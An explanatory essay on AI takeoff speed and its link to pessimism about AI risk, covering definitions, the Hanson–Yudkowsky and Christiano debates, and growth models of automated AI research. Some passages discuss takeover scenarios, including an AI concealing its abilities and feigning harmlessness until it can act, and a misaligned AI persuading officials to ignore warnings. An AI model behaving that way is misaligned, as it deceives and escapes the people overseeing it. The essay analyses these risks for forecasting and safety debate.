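# Fast and slow AI takeoff, and whether belief in a fast takeoff goes with pessimism

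## What takeoff speed means and what the claim about pessimism says

An AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human-level ability to ability far beyond it. People who study takeoff expect it to last anywhere from days to decades. The length matters because it determines how much time governments, companies and researchers would have to notice and correct problems. People often say that those who expect a fast takeoff are the ones who expect disaster. Whether this is true depends on what counts as fast and on which of three different claims the speaker means.

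### AGI, superintelligence, timelines and p(doom)

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work people do. Definitions vary, and the choice of definition changes forecasts a lot. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, defines AGI as systems able to perform most economically valuable work at or above human level. AI researchers in large surveys instead forecast high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In the 2023 survey that the review cites, the median date was 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for the full automation of labour, which also requires employers to adopt the machines.

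Superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans at almost all cognitive work. This threshold is also blurry, because the humans in the comparison could be those alive when the first AGI appears, or humans who keep improving with AI tools of their own. In the second case, the threshold rises as AI improves.

Timelines concern how long it will be until AGI arrives, while takeoff speed concerns how fast AI advances afterwards, so someone can consistently expect AGI in forty years and superintelligence a week later. But both depend on what counts as AGI. Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster of AI progress, argues on the blog Planned Obsolescence that people with the very shortest timelines, a year or two, are disproportionately forecasting a milder sort of AGI. A milder AGI arrives sooner and is further from superintelligence, so defining AGI this way gives a shorter timeline and a longer takeoff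 for the same course of events.

The last term is p(doom), a person's probability that AI causes human extinction or permanent disempowerment, meaning that people survive but lose control of their future for good. Not everyone counts both. The expert survey *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) uses the term for an AI-caused existential catastrophe and quotes estimates ranging from 99% (the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy) to effectively zero (the machine-learning pioneer Yann LeCun). In *My views on “doom”* (2023), Paul Christiano, who researches alignment (how to get AI systems to pursue what people want them to pursue), distinguishes dying from having a bad future, and sees a good chance of bad futures without extinction. These differences in definition can make comparisons between estimates misleading. A person who sees a 10% chance of extinction and a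 further 20% chance of permanent disempowerment can honestly report a p(doom) of 10% or of 30%.

### Clock time, world output and tasks

The classic measure of takeoff speed is clock time. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom measured the time from human-level AI to superintelligence. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. A takeoff of three weeks falls between moderate and fast. Matthew Barnett's 2020 taxonomy, *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, includes Bostrom's reasons for distinguishing these classes. A takeoff lasting decades would give governments time to react and developers time to test gradually more powerful systems. If it lasted hours or days, there would be so little time that events inside a single project could matter a great deal.

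Usage has since shifted toward shorter periods. In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra uses "fast" for the view that AI will become vastly superhuman within months of automating AI research, and "slow" for the view that the world will become unrecognisable within years of automating science. Both periods fall in Bostrom's moderate class, so two people can argue about fast and slow takeoff when Bostrom would have called both their views moderate.

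In 2018, Christiano proposed measuring takeoff speed by economic growth instead of elapsed time. By his test, takeoff is slow if world output completes a doubling within some four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. It is fast if the one-year doubling comes without that earlier four-year doubling. World output now doubles about every 25 years, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. That is growth of roughly 2.8% a year, whereas a four-year doubling needs about 19% a year and a one-year doubling needs 100%. A slow takeoff would therefore include several years of growth at about 19% before the first year of 100% growth.

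Daniel Kokotajlo, writing for the research group AI Impacts, searched historical estimates of gross world product for fast takeoffs in this sense, meaning doublings with no earlier doubling over a span up to four times as long. He found two apparent cases. Output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC, having never before doubled in as few as 4,000 years. It also doubled between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture, with no recorded doubling in the previous 24,000 years, although data for that period are sparse. Every doubling since 3000 BC has followed a slower one of the kind Christiano describes.

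In his *Takeoff speeds report* for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson defines takeoff as starting before human-level AI exists. His main measure is the time from AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could readily do 100% of them, with tasks weighted by their economic value. This measure covers what AI is able to do. Davidson treats the growth of its actual effects, which depend on deployment, separately as "impact takeoff". He expects that by the time AI can do 20% of the whole economy's cognitive tasks, it will be able to do more than 20% of AI research, which speeds up everything that follows. Takeoff is therefore longer when he counts only AI-research tasks.

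Davidson measures takeoff over a period that ends at about AGI, which is where the period Bostrom measures begins. A short period before AGI does not guarantee a short one after it.

Cotra considers both AGI and superintelligence too vague to serve as endpoints, so in Planned Obsolescence she proposes measuring takeoff by the pace of physical technology instead. She asks how many years of progress, at the old human pace, fields such as batteries, materials and robotics would make in each calendar year if AI took over all the intellectual work of their scientists and engineers. On the fast view, these fields would eventually make centuries of progress within months or even days. She suspects many sceptics would answer that research might go modestly faster, or that AI would merely keep it from slowing down, which would mean no takeoff at all.

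### Smooth or sudden, one project or many

A takeoff's speed is separate from whether it is continuous. A discontinuity is a jump in capability well above the earlier trend. A takeoff can be fast without one if capability rises smoothly but steeply enough to go from human level to superintelligence in months. A takeoff with a jump can still be slow, for example if AI reaches human level overnight and then needs thirty years to reach superintelligence.

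Christiano's "slow" takeoff is gradual at first and extremely quick later on. According to AISafety.info, a reference site on AI risk, he thinks it "very likely" that there will be an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up AI progress so much that years of advances take months or less. The forum post *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* argues that people have been using "slow" to mean "smooth", and that a smooth takeoff may well take less calendar time than a sudden one. If AI contributes to AI development throughout, each improvement helps to produce the next, whereas a sudden takeoff suggests that nobody seriously applied AI to AI development until near the end. This argument concerns what to expect on average and has no data behind it, but it shows that a more gradual takeoff could also be a shorter one.

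People also disagree about whether takeoff would be concentrated in one place or spread widely. Foom is the extreme form of fast takeoff, in which one system improves itself to superintelligence within hours to weeks. The word comes from a debate between Eliezer Yudkowsky, long the best-known voice predicting catastrophe from AI, and the economist Robin Hanson. Yudkowsky argued that takeoff would be sudden and local, and Hanson that it would be more gradual and spread across many participants, although according to AISafety.info both eventually expected very fast change. How concentrated the takeoff is affects who ends up with power. An actor with a large enough lead might gain a decisive strategic advantage, the ability to impose its will on all others. In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra gives the example of a six-month lead in AI that turns into a lead of centuries in weapons technology. If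 twenty firms and governments stayed level through an equally short takeoff, none of them would hold such a lead.

### The trouble with measuring takeoff by output

Gradual technical progress can look sudden in economic data. In a toy economy where AI does the same things people do, total output is human output, held fixed at 1, plus AI output.

If human output stays at 1 and AI output triples every year, the economy first doubles within one year when AI output goes from 1 to 3 and the total goes from 2 to 4. Four years before the start of that year, AI output was 1/81, so the total rose from 1.01 to 2 over those four years. That is almost a doubling, and a little ordinary growth in human output would complete it, so the takeoff is slow under Christiano's test.

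If AI output instead quadruples every year, the first one-year doubling of total output comes when AI output goes from 0.5 to 2, taking the total from 1.5 to 3. In the four years before that, the total had grown by only half. Ordinary growth in human output would not have turned that into a doubling, so the takeoff is fast. AI output grew along a smooth exponential in both cases, but for most of the time it was too small a share of the total to make a noticeable difference. In a real economy, people and machines also make each other more productive, which would bring some of the growth forward and push the result toward a slow takeoff. Economists and forecasters dispute how strong that effect would be.

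Kokotajlo objects to output as a measure on broader grounds. He argues that forecasters should focus on the point of no return, the time at which people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. Faster growth and a point of no return would both be effects of AI capabilities, but they may require different capabilities and follow after different delays. Speeding up the world economy requires people or AIs to design products, build factories and make AI cheap enough to replace workers in large numbers. A single very able system might be enough to become the power behind a political faction, even if it cost a million dollars a day to run. An AI with bad aims might need less capability than that if it only had to persuade officials to keep ignoring the few people warning about it.

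Kokotajlo's historical parallel is European conquest. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the world's oceans, yet world output was still roughly on its old trend, and its growth did not accelerate much until around 1850. He warns against relying on the parallel too heavily and concludes only that the point of no return could come years before or after growth accelerates, so growth is a noisy indicator of it.

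He would look at conditions in the period leading up to the point of no return instead of at output. In his sense, a takeoff is slower the more it has warning shots (visible but survivable AI failures that could prompt people to act), a variety of AI systems, widespread alarm about the risk, many competing projects and a generally strange and turbulent world. He accepts that nobody could score this precisely, but thinks the measure is worth the loss of precision.

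If a takeoff counts as fast because there are no warning shots or public alarm, it is harder to learn whether fast takeoffs are dangerous, a problem he does not dwell on. That absence is a large part of why a short takeoff might end badly, so fast takeoffs would be dangerous partly by definition. Christiano's test has a milder version of the problem. If growth stays near 5% a year until AI abruptly kills everyone, as Yudkowsky supposes, world output never doubles in four years and the takeoff cannot count as slow. Anyone who expects catastrophe before the economy has transformed must therefore give a slow takeoff low odds under this test, whatever they believe about how AI improves.

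### The same takeoff on three scales

A hypothetical scenario illustrates the differences. World output grows by 4, 6, 8 and 10% in four successive years and then doubles in the fifth. Meanwhile, the share of cognitive tasks that AI can do rises from 20% to 100% in three years, and AI reaches superintelligence six months later.

Output rose by about 31% in the four years before the one-year doubling (1.04 × 1.06 × 1.08 × 1.10 ≈ 1.31). Christiano's test requires a 100% rise for a slow takeoff, so this one is fast. Bostrom measures only the time from human-level AI to superintelligence, which is six months here, so the takeoff is moderate by his definition. Davidson's measure gives three years, which he does not label fast, moderate or slow.

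Small changes to the story can change whether the takeoff counts as fast under one definition but not the others. If firms adopt AI more eagerly and output grows by 15, 18, 20 and 25% in the first four years, output slightly more than doubles over that period. The takeoff is then slow under Christiano's test, even though AI's abilities develop exactly as before. If superintelligence instead takes fifteen years to arrive rather than six months, and the original growth figures still hold, the takeoff becomes slow under Bostrom's classification but remains fast under Christiano's. Two people who expect the same events could therefore give opposite answers to a survey question about "fast takeoff" that doesn't specify the measure.

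### Three readings of the claim about pessimism

The claim that belief in a fast takeoff goes with pessimism can be about people, about the world, or about an argument.

Read as a claim about people, it means that those who think a fast takeoff is likely give higher odds of catastrophe than those who don't. Cotra holds a similar view. In Planned Obsolescence, she suspects that many people who worry little about existential risk combine short timelines to AGI with a very slow takeoff, and she considers takeoff speed central to the disagreement about risk. This is an informed guess. A survey could test it by asking the same respondents about takeoff speed and the odds of catastrophe, using the same definitions, and checking whether their answers are correlated. The published views of prominent individuals are weaker evidence, because people with striking opinions are more likely to publish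 them.

A correlation between belief in a fast takeoff and pessimism would still need explaining. AI Impacts' *Against a General Factor of Doom* argues that some beliefs about AI should go together, but that people disagree about which. Christiano, for instance, seems to think that short timelines and fast takeoffs tend not to go together. If people's answers leaned the same way on every question, including questions with little logical connection, that would suggest a general factor of doom, meaning that people answer many separate risk questions from one overall level of pessimism.

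Read as a claim about the world, it means that a fast takeoff would raise the odds of catastrophe. A reply beneath the copy of *Against a General Factor of Doom* on the forum LessWrong contains the usual reason, which is that people would have less time to prepare, to react and to correct mistakes. Opinion surveys cannot establish this. The relevant quantity is conditional risk, the probability of catastrophe given a particular takeoff speed, and the evidence for it consists of reasoning about mechanisms and of forecasts in which one person gives a figure for each speed. If every takeoff counts as either fast or slow, the quantities fit together as follows:

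p(doom) = P(fast) × P(doom | fast) + P(slow) × P(doom | slow)

The formula shows why the claim about people can be true when the claim about the world is false, and vice versa. One forecaster might give a fast takeoff an 80% chance and put the risk of catastrophe at 10% if takeoff is fast and 5% if it is slow. Her p(doom) is 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.05, or 9%. A colleague might give a fast takeoff only a 10% chance but put the risk at 80% if it is fast and 50% if it is slow, which makes his p(doom) 53%. Both think speed makes things worse, but the one who expects a fast takeoff is much less worried. If instead everyone who expects a fast takeoff puts the risk at 60% regardless of speed, and everyone who expects a slow one puts it at 10% regardless of speed, a survey will find a strong correlation between expecting a fast takeoff and pessimism, even though no respondent thinks speed affects the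 risk.

The claim can be read as one about an argument, meaning that the case for catastrophe fails without a fast takeoff. Critics rely on this reading when they rebut foom and conclude that the danger has gone away. It is a much stronger claim than that speed raises the odds of catastrophe. The pessimistic colleague above accepts that speed raises the odds and still expects even chances of catastrophe in a slow takeoff. Testing the claim requires checking which premises in the arguments for catastrophe depend on a short takeoff. One sound argument that works over decades would refute it. The existence of people who expect a slow takeoff and have a high p(doom) is weaker evidence, because it shows only that they believe they have such an argument.

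## Arguments and analogies for a fast or a slow takeoff

Most of the arguments about takeoff speed come from a few people who have been answering one another since 2008. They largely agree that AI able to improve AI would eventually bring explosive change. They disagree about how much change weaker AI will bring to the world before then, and about whether the final stage would take hours or years.

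### Machines that design better machines

The mathematician I. J. Good gave the classic argument for an intelligence explosion in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, and human intelligence would soon be far behind. He guessed that the first ultraintelligent machine would use vast artificial neural circuitry, but his argument applies to any machine that designs machines better than people do.

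Good called this machine the last invention people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Gizmodo points out that writers who quote the passage nearly always omit the condition. They also omit the paper's opening sentence, in which Good, who hoped for the intelligence explosion he predicted, wrote that human survival depends on building such a machine early.

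His argument doesn't establish how long the explosion would take. Each machine might be only slightly better than the last and take longer to design, in which case progress would slow down. Yudkowsky gave a reason to expect a fast takeoff in a partly imagined argument with the futurist Ray Kurzweil, which Astral Codex Ten retells. Kurzweil expected the number of transistors on a chip to keep doubling about every 18 months, even after superintelligence. Yudkowsky asked him to suppose that the chip designers thought a million times faster than people. They would do a year's thinking in 31 seconds, so it would be odd if their next chip still took 18 months.

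If thinking were the only input, the 18 months would shrink to about 47 seconds. But designers also need factories and experiments, which don't speed up just because the designers do, so these would then limit the rate of progress. Yudkowsky's example therefore shows that the old rate is a poor guide once AI does the research, but not what the new rate would be.

### Hanson and the history of tools

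*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects the blog posts in which Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about foom in 2008. Hanson began by arguing that tools have always helped people improve other tools. Occasionally a set of tools improves together unusually fast, but these bursts tend to run out quickly. By his count, at most three of them in history have changed the growth rate of the world economy.

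Hanson asked readers to imagine a company called UberTool that plans to spend millions on tools that improve one another. The company would keep the improvements to itself and become productive enough to dominate most industries. An investor would want very good evidence before believing the plan would work. Hanson thought people should be equally doubtful about a small team of AIs, or a single AI, that improves itself in private and then takes over the world.

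Hanson's real-life example was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build a rapidly improving set of tools. By 1968 his team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext, email and video conferencing. Engelbart understood what computers would be good for long before almost anyone else, and his team used its tools to make better tools. Yet he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team broke up without having become radically productive. Hanson doubted that even a look at modern software would have helped the team much. He thought effective tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few large ones, and that the small ones accumulate across a large community of builders and users.

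The debate is about how unequal the gains would be as well as how fast they would come. Hanson expected one competitor to pull far ahead when quality depends on a few crucial choices or when each win makes the next one easier. He expected smaller leads when rivals can copy each other, share standards and buy each other's products. The kind of life we know seems to have wiped out every other kind on Earth, while the gains from farming and industry were spread much more evenly. He thought this was mainly because information leaked more easily in the later cases.

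Yudkowsky accepted these factors and added one he called recursivity, meaning how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its own further work. He thought this explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart's team did not. A computer mouse makes a programmer a little faster but doesn't change the programmer's brain, while an AI could rewrite the part of itself that does the rewriting. Hanson answered that he didn't see why AIs would build on their own successes any more than human teams do.

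Engelbart's failure is decent evidence that having the right ideas early isn't enough to take over an industry. It is weaker evidence about AI, because his tools didn't automate any of the thinking.

### The slightly worse version comes first

Christiano took over the gradualist side in 2018 with his essay "Takeoff speeds". Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) discussed it almost section by section, first in Yudkowsky's written comments and then in a long online chat.

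The essay's central argument is that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one, and that the slightly worse one would have nearly as large an effect on the world. To support the second claim, Christiano argues that if an AI able to take over the world is worth a given sum, it would almost certainly have been worth spending half that sum six months earlier to train one that could merely transform the economy, since its owner would collect six months of enormous profits. Similarly, if an AI would give its owner a decisive strategic advantage, a rival could have paid less for an earlier model and used its smaller military advantage to take what the first project had. The most powerful AI should therefore arrive in a world that earlier AI has already changed greatly.

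Yudkowsky accepts the first step in a weak sense. He says there is always some precursor, but it may have come only an hour earlier and had no notable effect. He rejects the second step outright, because a precursor with 95% of the ideas needn't have even 10% of the impact. For example, no cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin used nearly all the same ideas and handled a tenth as many transactions. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their Flyer, but these weren't aeroplanes that flew 80% slower.

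He also thinks the world has thresholds of its own. An AI that could hide 95% of what it was doing from its operators would have good reason to behave, because they might catch it, but one that could hide everything would be free to act. Astral Codex Ten gives a similar example with numbers. If an AI has an IQ of 200, doubles it every six months and needs 800 to build a superweapon, it should pretend to be harmless for a year. Its ability would rise smoothly, but observers would see no sign of danger until the catastrophe. This example assumes an AI that already has bad aims and can conceal them, so it doesn't support a fast takeoff in general.

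Regulation could have the same effect without any deception. Yudkowsky believes that approval times now hold back much of the economy more than a lack of cleverness does. Scientists can design a vaccine in a day and then wait far longer for permission to sell it. Similarly, AI might make self-driving cars practical a few years before the end of the world without many people ever riding in one. Christiano replied that plenty can still be improved, including factories, solar panels, robots and mining equipment, and that he would be surprised if every country refused to build.

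The disagreement about investment is harder to settle. Yudkowsky's favourite example of a jump is DeepMind's AlphaGo, which far surpassed earlier Go programs. Christiano thinks jumps like this happen when a large laboratory takes over a problem that individual programmers had been working on, and that they become much less likely once an industry has invested trillions. Yudkowsky doubts that the money would be spent on the approach that leads to AGI. Plenty of people were spending on transport when the Wright brothers built their aeroplane, and armies were spending far more on other weapons when physicists built the first atomic pile. If nobody else has recognised the path to AGI, he argues, someone could spend a billion dollars on it before anyone else has spent a hundred million.

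Christiano's argument is strong for anything that many people are already trying to buy, but much weaker for a design whose value isn't obvious until it works. He has to assume that AGI is in the first group.

### Chimpanzees and humans

Yudkowsky's main evidence that a small change can have a huge effect comes from human evolution. Humans and chimpanzees have very similar brains, but humans have reached the Moon and chimpanzees have made no progress towards it. According to Astral Codex Ten, the number of neurons roughly quadrupled between rhesus monkeys and chimpanzees, which are only somewhat cleverer, and roughly quadrupled again between chimpanzees and humans, who took over the planet. Natural selection adds only a few genes at a time, and it shaped human brains for tasks like chipping handaxes and outwitting other people, yet those brains can also do nuclear engineering. Yudkowsky infers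 that a small addition to some designs opens up many fields of ability at once.

The blog also uses the comparison to estimate how long AI would take to go from chimpanzee level to human level. About 7 million years separate humans from their last common ancestor with chimpanzees, out of roughly 500 million years since the Cambrian period. AI research was about 66 years old at the time of the debate, and the same fraction of 66 years is about 11 months. A chimpanzee-level AI probably couldn't double world output, so if AI followed evolution's schedule, this would be a fast takeoff by Christiano's test. However, nothing suggests that the two schedules should match, and the blog calls the comparison forced.

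Christiano considers this the best argument for a fast takeoff, but he thinks the analogy fails because of what evolution was selecting for. Evolution favours whatever helps an animal leave descendants in its present circumstances. A talent for science would have done little for a chimpanzee, so chimpanzees could have been one simple change away from it for a very long time without evolving it. AI developers want their systems to be useful and would make such a change as soon as they found it. Astral Codex Ten compares evolution to a company that designs brilliant products for years but forgets to have a sales department. When it finally opens one, sales shoot up overnight, but only because the chief executive had overlooked something obvious. Christiano thinks the AI counterpart of a chimpanzee would look nothing like a chimpanzee. In 2018 he thought that such an AI would almost certainly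 have been enough for a decisive strategic advantage if it had appeared that year.

Yudkowsky agreed that progress should look at least somewhat different when people are aiming for general ability. He objected that Christiano had shown only how AI might differ from evolution, and had then gone back to assuming smooth progress by default. Human evolution still shows that broadly capable designs exist. Researchers might come across one before narrower AI has had the years it needs to spread through the economy.

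*Continuing the takeoffs debate* examines Christiano's reply, asking whether simple changes would have made chimpanzees much better at accumulating culture and whether AI developers will keep pursuing every simple and powerful change. If developers overlook some of these changes, AI could suddenly leap ahead when they notice them. The post shifts only slightly toward expecting a very fast takeoff. A reader responded that what developers search for matters more than how well they search, and that even developers as clumsy as evolution would make fairly smooth progress if they kept judging their systems by usefulness.

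Christiano's explanation seems better to me in one important respect, because it accounts for the human case without requiring anything strange about intelligence. But it relies on developers being able to see that a change is useful while their systems are still weak.

### The nuclear pile

Good's and Christiano's arguments both apply to self-improvement. Christiano says that AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before AI that is great at it. Yudkowsky answers with an analogy to a nuclear pile, in which each neutron that splits an atom releases others that may split more. The outcome depends on the multiplication factor, the number of neutrons in one generation for each neutron in the generation before. A pile that starts with 1,000 neutrons has practically none left after 10,000 generations if the factor is 0.999, but about 22 million if it is 1.001. The two piles are almost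 identical, and an hour's work might turn one into the other. If AI has a similar threshold, a mediocre self-improver might come only a month, or even an hour, before a great one.

Astral Codex Ten finds the analogy to a nuclear chain reaction confusing, because AI research has no obvious counterpart to neutrons being lost. Improvements are kept, so any AI that can keep improving itself has already passed the threshold, however slowly it works. The blog gives the example of an immortal Elon Musk with a computer for a brain, who takes a year to find a change that raises his IQ by one point. The second point might take longer because he has used up the easiest idea, or less time because he is now slightly smarter. Whether he speeds up depends on which effect is stronger, a question researchers study with growth models of AI research.

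In Christiano's picture, people and AI start out working together, and at some point AI doubles the speed of the whole field of AI research. Doubling the speed again might then take six months, and the next doubling three. He thinks AI should overtake human researchers when it is about as good as they are, while progress is still running at roughly the familiar pace. He sees no reason for this to happen only once AI can double its abilities in ten seconds. He therefore estimates that the next stage will take about a year instead of weeks.

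AI could go from useless to overwhelming in a day only if there were a wide range of ability over which better AI gave researchers almost no extra help. Astral Codex Ten doubts that such a range exists, because in some laboratories interns do much of the work but still need a brilliant professor for the hardest problems. The pile analogy doesn't show why AI couldn't give similar partial help.

Human obstacles could create a gap anyway. Christiano said a sudden takeoff would be very likely if, for reasons unrelated to AI's abilities, people refused or were unable to use it to speed up AI research, and then one day changed their minds. He also admitted that he would be wrong if human gatekeepers always kept the field from doubling its speed.

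Even a continuous takeoff could be steep, and *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* compares it to skiing down Mount Everest.

### What each side conceded in 2021

Christiano claimed that a slow takeoff means AI has a larger impact on the world, sooner. In their exchange, Yudkowsky called this phrasing disingenuous. Suppose one forecaster expects superintelligence in 2060 after ten years of upheaval, and another expects it in 2035 with hardly any warning. The first expects AI to transform the world longer before superintelligence arrives, but in a later year, 2050 rather than 2035. Christiano's "sooner" is true relative to the arrival of superintelligence, while Yudkowsky was counting from 2021.

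Yudkowsky conceded some points. He found it very plausible that the first AI with general ability would be less sophisticated than a chimpanzee's brain. He could imagine AGI emerging from a crowded, well-funded industry, though he thought the history of technology made this less likely. His model also allowed AI to push world growth to 10% a year before the end, which he agreed would look much more like Christiano's forecast than his own. He said he had also been wrong in his debate with Hanson, but in the other direction, because AI progress between 2015 and 2020 had been more abrupt than even he expected.

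Astral Codex Ten reports that Christiano gives a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance. In the chat, he said his view would move toward Yudkowsky's if research spending rose from $100 billion to $1 trillion in a single year. In a related discussion, he said that if the decisive period came within ten years, he would expect a very fast takeoff, with a median length of perhaps a year and very likely at least two months. That would leave no time for broad economic effects first. By his reasoning, short timelines make a fast takeoff more likely, even for someone who believes that technology improves gradually.

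Christiano and Yudkowsky had trouble finding anything to bet on (they later settled on a mathematics olympiad), because Christiano expected steady growth and Yudkowsky expected much the same until the very end. Christiano complained that someone who makes no predictions can't claim afterwards that events proved him right. However, Christiano expected trillions of dollars of investment in AI before the end, and probably trillions in revenue, which Yudkowsky said sounded "pretty darn prohibited" on his own model.

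### What language models do to these arguments

Good's reasoning doesn't depend on how anyone builds the first machine, and he was right that neural networks were a good bet. Hanson expected AI to begin with uploads, computer copies of scanned human brains, but machine learning has advanced much faster than scanning. Yudkowsky also argues that GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, refuted Hanson's expectation that AI would stay specialised. Hanson's point about thousands of small insights could still be right despite both mistakes, since it concerns how innovation works and applies to language models as much as to uploads.

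Much of the disagreement between Yudkowsky and Christiano depends on how progress is measured. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten noted that the GPT models mostly continued an existing trend in perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. The writer Gwern Branwen replied that nobody could have said in advance which perplexity would make a model useful. He said that a model scoring 0.95 on a related scale was a laughable toy, one scoring 0.90 was still largely useless, and one scoring 0.80 was valuable. Yudkowsky took this as support for his view, because a smooth trend is little help in predicting the abilities people care about if they appear at unknown points along it. Christiano answered that he was happy to predict revenue or jobs instead, and that he expected those to change gradually too.

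In 2023 a defender of slow takeoff argued that AI revenue could be evidence for his view. Suppose those who expect a fast takeoff think growth will explode once general AI earns somewhere between $10 million and $10 trillion a year, with equal odds for each of the six factors of ten in that range. At about $1 billion a year, his guess for 2023, AI had already passed two of the six without an explosion, which ruled out a third of the fast view's range. Those who expect a slow takeoff had predicted that AI would pass this level, so the evidence favoured them by 3 to 2. At $100 billion a year it would favour them by 3 to 1.

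Steven Byrnes, who studies how AI might work more like a human brain, rejected the calculation. He expected a fast takeoff from a kind of AI that didn't exist yet, so he said his view implied nothing about how much money language models would earn. Physicists, he said, don't fault the conservation of energy because it can't be used to predict the half-life of tritium. His opponent replied that the view must imply something about language models. If they transform the world before the other kind of AI arrives, the takeoff is slow whatever comes later, so Byrnes had to believe that they would level off before then, and each increase in their revenue made that less likely.

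In *Foom & Doom* (2025), Byrnes says he expects superintelligence to come from a new and relatively simple learning algorithm, closer to the one in the human brain, and not from larger language models. In the 2023 exchange, he said that language models are very good at recombining ideas people already had, but he doubted that they could keep inventing new concepts, correcting their own mistakes and learning permanently from both without going wrong. An AI that could do this would improve for as long as it ran, much as AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo, improved by playing against itself. He thought it plausible that radically superhuman AI would follow within two years of researchers generally learning how to build such a system. Since he expects language models to stop short of this, he considers their success weak evidence of how fast the final stage will go.

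This argument depends more than the others on a particular route to AGI. Byrnes estimates that over 95% of people working on AI safety and governance think language models are on a smooth path to superintelligence. If they are right, his main reason for expecting foom no longer holds.

Even if they are wrong, Byrnes could still be wrong about speed. One researcher who answered him expects takeoff to last from six months to a few years, with some chance that it takes closer to a decade, and says this doesn't depend much on language models leading all the way to superintelligence. He gives about a 65% chance that language models are the main route to AGI if it arrives before 2035, but perhaps only 30% that superintelligence comes basically from scaling them up. He expects any new method to need a lot of computing power at first and to work badly before it works well, which is Christiano's argument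 applied to an algorithm that nobody has invented yet. He gives about a 3% chance that a small team with fewer than 32 top-end AI chips goes from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks, assuming that no larger group has got there first and that others aren't deliberately holding back.

He still gives about a 10% chance to a sudden advance worth at least two years of ordinary progress before AI can fully automate AI research, and about 20% to one at some point before extreme superintelligence. He counts the huge investment in AI as evidence for a slower takeoff, because gradualists predicted it and Yudkowsky didn't, but only at odds of about 2 to 1, which would barely change the mind of someone who had been very confident in foom. These are his rough guesses, which he says he might revise on reflection.

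Another participant in that discussion agreed that a new method would improve gradually but still expected a jump in its usefulness. Suppose a person charges $100 to do a task and $10 to check it. As AI gets better at the task, the cost falls toward $10 but can't go lower while someone still has to check the work. Once the AI is reliable enough to go unchecked, the cost drops to almost nothing. An employer would see years of modest savings and then suddenly need no staff, even though the AI had improved steadily.

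## Growth models of AI that does AI research

Better AI gives a laboratory more research labour, but discoveries get harder to make as research advances. Most recent work on the intelligence explosion represents these opposing effects with some version of a model that Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe technological progress in whole economies.

### The feedback equation

Let S be the quality of AI software, measured so that when S doubles, the same chips can run twice as many copies of an equally able AI. Let L be the amount of research labour. Software then grows at the proportional rate

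g = c × L^λ × S^(−β)

where c is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra labour helps. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers make software improve twice as fast. A lower value means that they partly duplicate each other's work or have to wait for one another. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. At β = 1, a team of fixed size makes progress half as fast, in percentage terms, each time software doubles.

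For growth to stay steady, labour has to rise fast enough to offset the harder ideas. If L doubles, L^λ rises by a factor of 2^λ, and S can rise by a factor of 2^(λ/β) before g falls back to where it started. The ratio λ/β is the returns to research effort, r, the number of times software doubles for each doubling of research effort. (When effort grows steadily, the yearly amount and the running total double together, so it makes no difference here which one a researcher counts.)

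Full automation closes the loop. Once AI does all the research, doubling S doubles the number of AI researchers that the same chips can run, so L is proportional to S. Putting S in place of L gives

g = c′ × S^(λ−β)

with a new constant c′. If r is above 1, λ is larger than β, and growth speeds up as software improves. If r is exactly 1, the exponent is zero and growth continues at the same rate. If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last.

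Suppose λ is 1 and the first doubling after full automation takes six months. At r = 1.5, β is 2/3, so each doubling multiplies the growth rate by 2^(1/3), or about 1.26. Each doubling therefore takes about 79% as long as the one before.

| r | Length of the first four doublings (months) | Software after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 6, 4.8, 3.8, 3.0 | about 190 times better |
| 1 | 6, 6, 6, 6 | 16 times better |
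| 0.7 | 6, 8.1, 10.9, 14.6 | about 7.6 times better |

Software still improves more than sevenfold in two years at r = 0.7. A low r therefore allows a burst of progress that later fades.

At r = 1.5, each doubling is so much shorter than the last that infinitely many fit into about 29 months. The twentieth takes about two days and leaves software a million times better, and the thirtieth takes five hours. Nobody could train and test a new AI system in that time, but the equation has no term for the speed of chips or for problems that researchers must solve one after another. Some constraint missing from the equation must therefore take over before the 29 months are up. Long before then, r would probably change, since it must drop below 1 as software approaches its physical limits.

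### What researchers have estimated

The most widely used estimates of r come from Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, an article for the research group Epoch AI. They looked at computer vision, language models and reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and reward. They measured research effort by the number of papers published in each field, and software quality by estimates of how much less computing power (compute) it takes to train a later program to match an earlier one. Their central estimates of r range from 1.2 to 1.9.

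The ranges around these figures are wide. According to the analysis, there is a 90% chance that the true value for language models is between 1.07 and 3.21 (the 90% credible interval). The intervals for the other two fields, 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, include values at which progress fades.

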